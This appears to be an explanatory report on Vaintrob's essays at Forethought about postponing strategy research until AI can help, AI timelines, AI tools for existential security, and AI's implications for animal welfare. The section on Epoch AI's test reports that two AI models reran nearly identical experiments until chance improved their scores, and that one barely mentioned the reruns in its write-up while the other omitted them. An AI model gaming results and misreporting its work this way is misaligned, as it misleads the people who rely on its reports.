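The main objection came from the philosopher Toby Ord, who agreed that timing matters but thought that uncertainty weakens its effect considerably. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a late-stage topic receives over 100 times as much work before anyone needs the answer, and a 50% chance that it receives little or no extra work. The second outcome could happen if the intelligence explosion occurs inside a company that doesn't study the topic, if the topic requires abilities that improve more slowly, or if people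 need the answer earlier than expected.

Today's work then keeps its full value in half the cases and at most a hundredth of it in the others. More generally, if the chance that later work makes it obsolete is *p*, the share of its value that remains is at most (1 − *p*) + *p*/100. Ord worked out the cases of 50% and 90%.

| Chance that later work makes today's obsolete | Value that remains | Reduction |
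|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.5% | about 2 times |
| 90% | 10.9% | about 9 times |
| 99% | 2.0% | about 50 times |
| 100% | 1.0% | 100 times |

Discounting the value of late-stage work by a factor of two often won't change what a person should do. Researchers contribute far more to some topics than others, so someone's best late-stage project could easily be more than twice as good as their best early-stage one. A discount of about tenfold is a strong reason to switch, though there are still some exceptions. Ord concluded that timing should be an important factor in choosing a topic but shouldn't rule topics out by itself.

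The same reasoning gives a rule for the whole field. Effort does the most good when the next hour of work is worth the same on every topic. Under logarithmic returns, the total work on equally important topics should then be proportional to the chance that AI won't make that work obsolete. For every 100 people working on a topic with no chance of obsolescence, 50 should work on one with a 50% chance, and 10 on one with a 90% chance. If the last topic is five times as important as the others, it should also get 50 people, who could do far more than a first-pass analysis. But the rule counts past work too, so a late-stage topic that has already been studied heavily might need no new researchers.

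Ord noted that his result might depend on considering only two cases, no help and overwhelming help, and he wasn't sure how best to relax that assumption. Adding a middle case changes little if the help in that case is still large. For example, with a 50% chance of no extra work, a 25% chance of ten times as much and a 25% chance of 100 times, today's work keeps about 53% of its value, nearly all of it from the case with no extra work.

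Cotton-Barratt accepted the mathematics but disagreed with treating uncertainty as a "haircut", a percentage taken off a topic's value. Work on a puntable question is useful mainly in worlds where AI help fails to arrive, so he thought researchers should picture those worlds and ask what would be useful in them. He expected them to be significantly worse than worlds where help comes in time, but was unsure where researchers today can make more difference. That could matter as much as the probabilities, because if the work did three times as much good in worlds without help as Ord's calculation assumes, the ninefold reduction at 90% would shrink to about threefold. Researchers could also try to make the help more likely to arrive, by working on the AI tools.

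He also doubted that 90% confidence is hard to reach. In something like a technological singularity, AI would advance on very many fronts, and some things people eventually want to do would be tremendously harder than others. He thought it a safe bet, at over 90%, that someone will have done a useful piece of research once it has become very easy, though not necessarily as soon as it becomes feasible. Similarly, people before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that humanity would have much more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone reached the moon. He thought that useful AI tools for strategy were an obvious thing to build and that enough people would want them. He would bet part of the field's effort on this default, but not all of it.

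Ord answered that conditioning is technically correct but may not change much. A researcher on a late-stage topic can work as though no advanced AI advice will be available, but conditioning is harder when choosing between topics. He agreed that trying to bring about the AI help could be important. He still thought that some questions could pass 90% probability, but not many, because outside researchers may lack access to the best tools, ideas need time to spread before a decision, and AI's engineering abilities may take off well before its conceptual and philosophical ones.

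The disagreement over 90% matters because the value of today's work falls steeply above that figure. At 99%, the work has less than a fifth of the value it has at 90%, and postponing a topic starts to look like filtering it out. Cotton-Barratt's analogy supports that level of confidence for questions like how to divide up galaxies, which many other achievements have to precede. It is less convincing for AI welfare or the first superintelligent systems, where people may have to act soon after AI becomes capable enough to advise them.

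### Preparation, norms and handing over

Other commenters questioned what the argument covers. One pointed out that strategy is almost purely intellectual work, which AI could speed up enormously, whereas many preparations, such as monitoring and defence against biological threats, have unavoidable delays. Building coalitions and spreading well-informed views also take time. If later stages move fast, people who wait for better advice may have no time left to act on it. Identifying slow preparations is therefore an urgent strategy question. This objection is compatible with the essay, which includes the question of which mitigations people should ramp up early.

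Another commenter agreed that the detailed welfare questions could wait but thought other AI welfare work was much more worth doing now. They argued that early norms may become entrenched, so researchers should try to prevent bad ones or establish good ones that impose little burden. The commenter expected the authors to disagree, but the authors also allow for provisional measures and ask which trends will last. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much of this work to do.

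The same commenter asked why Forethought should work on strategy at all if so much of the plan is to leave the research to AI, and whether its researchers should instead put everything into making that handover go well. The commenter then suggested that strategy research might itself help with the handover. It could produce training data for AI, and working on a topic that could wait teaches people what good work on it looks like, just as it is easier to hire for a job you know how to do. That is a reason to study some late-stage questions even if AI will later redo the results.

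Handing questions over to AI also requires deciding which ones people should answer themselves. In *What would adults in the room know about AI risk?*, Hadshar worries about mistakes in both directions, and separates the questions that AI can answer well and safely from those that humans ought to answer. The calculation of obsolescence applies only to the first group. If people should decide for themselves what kind of future they want, their own thinking about it isn't obsolete merely because AI could produce an answer faster.

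### When will AI be able to do this research?

Postponing a question works only if AI becomes good at strategy research before the question becomes urgent. By late 2026 there was strong evidence that AI was speeding up AI research, but much less evidence about its effect on strategy research.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such AI could presumably do strategy research. If it arrives by then, the early period would end near the short end of the 1.5-to-15-year range,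 since 2028 begins 22 months after the punting essay appeared.

Lifland and colleagues' largest piece of evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive model. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) judged from the same report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report. The estimate covers one company and is imprecise; METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical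 rate. A forecast that relies on it this heavily could therefore change again.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reports less impressive results from a direct test. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a new training technique. They compared the results with a human technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. After adjusting for slower training, they found that Sol's method achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, while Fable 5's brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still didn't fully solve the task. The test covers a single technique, and Owen and Bye stress that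 progress has been exceptionally fast.

AI can speed up a company's research considerably without being able to direct it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, describes agents that write code, run experiments and sometimes test their own ideas, while people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Those two tasks make up much of a strategist's job. Strategy research also lacks the quick checks that help agents elsewhere. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that agents have progressed on tasks where success is easy to verify but remain weak at open-ended work. Epoch's researchers could catch inflated results by examining the training runs, but nobody can use a similar check on a forecast of how power will shift between governments and companies. The punting essay lists this problem among the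 early challenges, as the risk that AI buries researchers in "convincing-seeming slop".

Philosophy offers some evidence on Ord's worry that AI's conceptual abilities will lag. Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, reports that journals receive many AI-generated papers of dubious quality, but expects AI to eventually drive a significant portion of philosophical research. Clay (2026), in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, describes a working prototype that develops arguments, examines objections and records its reasoning for later inquiries. The prototype covers philosophical questions about AI research, and its developers want it to help decision-makers. This supports Cotton-Barratt's expectation that people will want to build such tools, but doesn't show that the prototype's judgement is good enough to rely on.

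Shorter timelines don't necessarily mean that more questions can wait, because they bring forward the decisions as well as the AI help. Suppose AI research becomes largely automatic in 2027 while AI's strategic judgement still needs close human checking. People could then face decisions about aligning superintelligence during the early period, and they would need the plans that the essay advises them to postpone. Lifland and colleagues already think companies are not on track to align even a superhuman AI researcher. Decisions about dividing galaxies would probably still be far enough away to leave to later researchers.

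## How the essays relate to Vaintrob's work at Forethought

Postponing questions relies on AI help arriving in time, and part of Vaintrob's work at Forethought aims to make that more likely. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue for speeding up particular uses of AI. They write for people who work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe.

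### Speeding up useful tools

The agenda covers three groups of tools. Epistemic tools, such as forecasting systems and fact-checkers, help people understand what is happening. Coordination tools help them reach agreements and keep them. The third group targets particular dangers, for example by automating AI safety research or screening for dangerous viruses.

On Forethought's podcast, Vaintrob described how a negotiation tool might work. Each round takes time and effort, so the parties usually revise a proposal only a few times. If each party gave an AI delegate its preferences and told it what it could reveal, the delegates could try a huge number of proposals and bring back the promising ones. A system that both sides trust could also examine secret information and then delete it. For example, it could inspect a country's data centre and report to a rival only whether the country was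 keeping to their agreement.

Companies will build many of these tools anyway, and Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt find it hard to imagine bringing one forward by decades. They think a deliberate push might gain weeks or months for the most profitable tools, and many months or even years for others. That could be enough for a defence to arrive before the danger it is meant for. People could speed up these tools by collecting training data, designing performance tests, building software around existing models, persuading AI companies to set aside computing power, or making the tools easier to adopt. They can often do this without anyone else's agreement, whereas delaying a dangerous technology may require consensus.

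The authors suggested that perhaps 30% of people in the existential risk field should already be focusing on this. One commenter thought the figure should be closer to 5%. The commenter argued that politicians and businesses would pay for forecasting and negotiation tools, so the field should concentrate on automating safety and governance research, for which its own drafts and meeting notes are valuable training data. One author replied that having the other tools even slightly earlier could matter, and that whichever company leads in AI also has an obvious interest in automating safety research. This undermines the commenter's distinction between the two kinds of tool, but it doesn't justify the 30% figure.

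Between February and April 2026, Forethought posted four sets of design sketches for such tools. The sketches, which also appear in Vaintrob's list of Forum posts, cover collective epistemics (how groups work out what is true), "angel-on-the-shoulder" tools, strategic awareness, and coordination that favours defence. Vaintrob has said that a major motive was to give people a nearby target they can picture, even if it is flawed.

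The 2025 agenda already contained the idea behind the punting essay. It warned that some current work would soon be obsolete, and that people could sometimes wait and have it done with less effort later. Better tools bring forward the research capacity that makes waiting safe. In terms of Toby Ord's calculation, they raise the chance that later work makes today's obsolete. If that chance rises from 90% to 95%, today's work on a late-stage question keeps about 6% of its value instead of 11%. Building tools and studying late-stage questions by hand are therefore partly substitutes, because success at the first makes the second less useful.

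The benefit disappears if the tools speed up AI in general and bring the decisions forward by the same amount. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) responds that some applications, such as negotiation tools, seem peripheral to core AI progress. This response is less convincing for automated safety research, since an AI that can run safety experiments can probably run capabilities experiments too.

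### Reach and precision

In a 2026 quick take, Vaintrob describes a trade-off between precision and reach, which several of these pieces rely on. People can aim at something specific and nearby, where they can predict their effect (precision), or at something larger and further away, where they can't (reach). The loss of precision is a problem for anyone who wants a particular outcome rather than just influence.

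Vaintrob suggests looking for features of the world that carry an effect further before it fades or gets distorted. The best targets are close enough for people to understand and act on, but also shape much of what follows. Vaintrob calls them "causal chokepoints" and warns that even good ones are leaky.

Revolutions illustrate what happens without such a channel. Vaintrob asked Claude about the leaders of successful revolutions, and its answer suggested that they stayed in power for at least five years in only 5 to 7 of 29 cases and rarely achieved their stated political goals. This was a quick check with a chatbot, so it illustrates the idea more than it supports it. Vaintrob also connects the trade-off to their advice on rough calculations. An estimate of the value of influencing distant galaxies has enormous reach but almost no precision.

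Vaintrob wrote most of the quick take while working with Cotton-Barratt and Oliver Sourbut on Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), which they shared on the Forum in January 2026. The article proposes that the first big changes AI causes could be a chokepoint, because they affect who has power and what tools people have when later changes arrive. It compares three paths to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

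| Path | What happens first | What to prepare for now |
|---|---|---|
| Silent intelligence explosion | AI has modest effects until a breakthrough leads rapidly to superintelligence | Automating safety research and perhaps a coordinated slowdown |
| Turbocharged economy | AI agents drive growth and many people lose their jobs | Directing huge amounts of AI labour, and governments that can't keep up |
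| Epistemics first | AI becomes part of how people find information and make decisions | Ambitious coordination, and assistants that mislead their users |

The authors think many people assume the first path without defending it. Vaintrob wrote when introducing the article on the Forum that if this assumption is wrong, most preparation for advanced AI could end up almost worthless. People could try to change the order of the transformations or improve how the early ones go. The authors also argue that only people alive before the first transformation can work on it, while later people, with far more AI labour, can handle the later ones. Two months later, the punting essay applied the same reasoning to research questions.

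The authors consider two reasons for betting on the silent path. AGI might arrive too quickly for earlier AI to change much, or people might have unusual influence if nobody else is paying attention. They find neither compelling. Today's systems already seem close to what several transformations require, and technology rarely advances in large jumps. They also find many proposals for the silent path underwhelming, though they call this a subjective judgement. In its November 2026 update, the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless there is a deliberate slowdown. That strengthens the first reason, because it leaves less time for anything else to change. Speed alone doesn't make the path silent, however, and chatbots are already very widely used, though this isn't yet a transformation. About a billion people were using them every week by the end of 2025, according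 to the newsletter version, Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*.

It is also unclear whether anyone can predict the early changes well enough to steer them. The newsletter version quotes a 1991 argument for hypertext, the linked text that later became the basis of the web. Its writer was optimistic about the technology but doubted that it would reach as many readers as serious books. The newsletter uses this example to show how hard it is to anticipate big transitions, but the example also counts against the newsletter's own plan, because early transformations may be easier to predict than later ones and still be too hard to predict.

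A chokepoint can spread harm as well as good. One reader worried that an authoritarian government might get the best strategic tools first and use them to make its power permanent, perhaps without the public ever learning the tools existed. Vaintrob shared the worry and replied that it matters who adopts the tools, not just how well they are designed. Sourbut added that it is often easier to check whether a plan concentrates power than to devise the plan. That helps defenders as long as they can see the plan and know what to look for.

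### What would still help animals?

In *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, Vaintrob and West (2025) apply similar reasoning to a field outside AI. The review had 163 karma in the listing, the most of any of Vaintrob's Forum posts on AI from 2025 to May 2026. Anima International, an animal advocacy organisation, commissioned Ben West to advise on the subject, and Vaintrob joined in their own time. The two spent about three days on the review, and both know more about AI than about animal advocacy.

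The review divides the future into a fairly normal era and a transformed one. Vaintrob and West expect little about the world to be the same by about 2035. Most current ways of helping animals depend on companies, laws and markets that may not survive the change. For example, a promise by McDonald's to buy only cage-free eggs helps hens only while McDonald's, eggs and cages all still exist.

They therefore advise advocates to count only the benefits that arrive before the transformation, unless there is a specific reason to expect an effect to last. Without such a reason, they would value later effects at roughly zero, because an intervention whose effects can't be traced could just as easily do harm. They reject the argument that the enormous stakes justify acting on a tiny chance of success, and Vaintrob rejected it too a month later in the essay on ITN estimates. The discount can be large.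 In an analysis of Anima's work in Poland, a rough adjustment for AI reduced the median estimate of how long companies' commitments would stay relevant from 37 years to 9. That removes about three quarters of a commitment's value if it helps the same number of animals each year.

Vaintrob and West favour projects that produce results quickly, such as using AI in ordinary advocacy. They also recommend raising money from people who have invested in AI and building skills useful in many possible futures. For the transformed era, they mainly suggest research on preventing bad lock-ins, decisions that become very hard to reverse. The US Department of Agriculture, for instance, buys surplus farm products. If AI enforced a policy like that indefinitely, farms could keep raising animals even after people stopped eating them.

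They advise against building a mass movement around AI and animals, and against campaigns over precision livestock farming, which uses technology to monitor and manage farm animals. They also doubt that farming will remain the main source of animal suffering. Some new technology will probably replace farmed animals, just as tractors replaced oxen, and the animals that remain will mostly be wild ones that people keep for sentimental reasons. They found few concrete projects to fund and didn't recommend moving large sums into the field.

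They have mixed feelings about training AI systems to care about animals, which has received much of the field's attention. Developers may abandon today's training methods, and competition may shape what AI systems do more than their values do. Even well-meant values could have bad effects if they become permanent. West gave the example of a declaration of the rights of Mother Earth that protects the genetic integrity of all beings. If enforced literally, it could prevent people from modifying farmed animals to feel less pain.

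Lewis Bollard, who funds farm animal welfare work, raised the most prominent objection. He described six possible situations in 2050 and thought a cage-free pledge would still matter in three of them. He didn't see why the other three were obviously more likely. Michael Dickens then gave his own probabilities.

| Situation in 2050 | Does the pledge still matter? | Dickens's estimate |
|---|---|---|
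| No physical humans remain | No | 65% |
| People eat completely different food | No | 15% |
| Radical change, and people no longer want McDonald's | No | Low |
| Radical change, but McDonald's survives | Yes | Low |
| AGI changes about as much as the internet did | Yes | About zero |
| No AGI | Yes | 15% |

West replied that a world where McDonald's has no human workers would be very strange. Companies had already used a 40% rise in egg prices as an excuse to abandon their pledges, and a complete economic upheaval would be a better one. He added that the review claimed only that advocates shouldn't assume by default that a pledge keeps its value.

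That claim is much weaker than saying later effects have no value, and the difference could change which projects look best. Suppose a pledge helps equally in each of 37 years, 10 of them before the transformation, and has a 15% chance of surviving it. The later 27 years are then worth about 4 years of benefit, which makes the pledge about 40% more valuable than if only the first 10 years counted.

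Michael St Jules argued that cage-free pledges might survive the transformation because most of the same people would still be alive ten years later, with many of the same tastes. He also pointed out that they might be so rich that the extra cost of cage-free eggs no longer mattered. Companies might then have switched without a pledge, so a pledge could last for decades and still achieve little after the transformation.

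Another commenter thought there was a more than 50% chance that AGI's impact is over ten years away or not that radical, which would make a ten-year cutoff too strict. Vasco Grilo agreed, but calculated the cutoff's effect on a project that gives shrimp farmers stunning equipment. Donations take about 1.6 years to produce results, and he assumed the benefits last ten years. If the transformation is ten years away, a cutoff at that point preserves 84% of this fast project's value, but if it is five years away, only 34%.

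A later Forum post, *The future will be weirder than that*, argues that either AI progress will slow down or superintelligence will make the world radically strange, and that there is no plausible future in which transformative AI and factory farming coexist. In the review, Vaintrob and West had also allowed for a middle case, in which AI matters enormously without transforming everything.

### Disputes over reasoning and range

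In *The AI Adoption Gap* (Forethought, 2025), Vaintrob argues that the US federal government is adopting AI too slowly. Vaintrob fears that it won't be able to respond to emergencies caused by AI or to oversee companies that use AI well, and that it may rush to catch up in a crisis. The article recommends careful adoption, along with backup capacity outside government, such as teams of experts that agencies could borrow.

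Michael Dickens thought Vaintrob seemed to have chosen the conclusion first and then collected justifications. He argued that officials who depend on AI might be reluctant to restrict it, that government contracts would help AI companies grow, and that regulation was held back more by a lack of political will than by a lack of competence. Vaintrob agreed with some of these points and disputed others in a long comment. Dickens replied that the comment felt like the output of a reasoning process, which the article hadn't, and that passages he had thought contradictory now made sense together, though he still disagreed with parts of it. He guessed that Vaintrob had avoided the comment's informal style in the article because it seemed too personal or lacked authority. If he was right, the article's more formal style hid the reasoning he wanted to see, a drawback that Vaintrob's essay on error-aversion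 doesn't discuss.

Another reader doubted that the topic was a priority, since many people already care about government efficiency. Vaintrob agreed that this was a key question and was "definitely not sure" of the answer. On LessWrong, a related forum, a commenter on *The AI Adoption Gap* objected that a government would still have to approve, buy and learn to use any emergency tool that outsiders had prepared, which could take as long as developing its own. The objection also applies to the wider tools agenda, and Vaintrob said on the podcast that adoption worried them. They also suggested there improving systems that people already use and working with decision-makers who want help.

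The other dispute was about Forethought. In the comments on Vaintrob's October 2025 post, *A personal take on why you should work at Forethought (maybe)*, they wrote that most of the group's work builds on ideas that defer, at least in significant part, to a fairly narrow cluster of AI worldviews. Their example was the outlook of Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about the danger of AI systems seeking power, and others with similar views.

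Max Dalton, a colleague, agreed that most of the group apart from Vaintrob held somewhat similar views, but didn't think deference was the main reason. The reason matters because agreement is better evidence when people reasoned independently than when they trusted the same source. Dalton also wanted colleagues who would explore other perspectives, and noted that Vaintrob already provided some of that variety.

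OscarD, a Forum user, mostly agreed with Vaintrob (about 80%). He thought hiring people with very different basic assumptions, such as those who see AI as a normal technology, would be frustrating and unproductive, though inviting them for a week might be great. Vaintrob replied that they weren't asking for people already committed to a rival view, and that shared foundations are useful. MacAskill was more open to hiring such people, but wrote that they would need some other reason to be at Forethought, such as working on space governance, or wanting to explain why AI won't change the world much and answer the counterarguments.

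### Where the essays press against the agenda

The punting essay lowered the priority of space governance more than that of any other field, four months after MacAskill gave it as a reason to join Forethought. A similar tension exists over AI welfare, which MacAskill's *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* lists among the neglected areas the movement should take up, along with AI persuasion and the concentration of human power. The punting essay postpones detailed questions about AI welfare but supports work on persuasion and power more strongly, because AI could change both before it can do much strategy research.

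Vaintrob's warnings about ITN estimates also apply to the tools agenda, which describes its work as under-explored relative to its importance. By Vaintrob's later standard, that assessment would have to count commercial spending on forecasting, fact-checking and negotiation software, as the commenter who preferred 5% suggested. In the ITN essay, Vaintrob also admits to inflated estimates for "preparing for the intelligence explosion", a field that includes much of this work.

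The agenda also recommends new benchmarks, because developers tend to improve whatever a test measures. But as with FrontierMath, a forecasting assistant could raise its score by learning one common type of question, without helping anyone make better decisions. On the podcast, Vaintrob suggested testing whether people are better informed after using a tool, which is closer to the real goal.

The case for postponing questions also depends on the worldviews that Vaintrob called narrow. If AI progress stalls, or if AI stays weak at strategy, AI won't provide the extra research capacity. A colleague who keeps studying space governance, or a sceptic of the kind MacAskill would consider hiring, insures against that possibility. Ord's rule for dividing effort supports having some of this insurance, because it gives postponed topics fewer researchers but rarely none.
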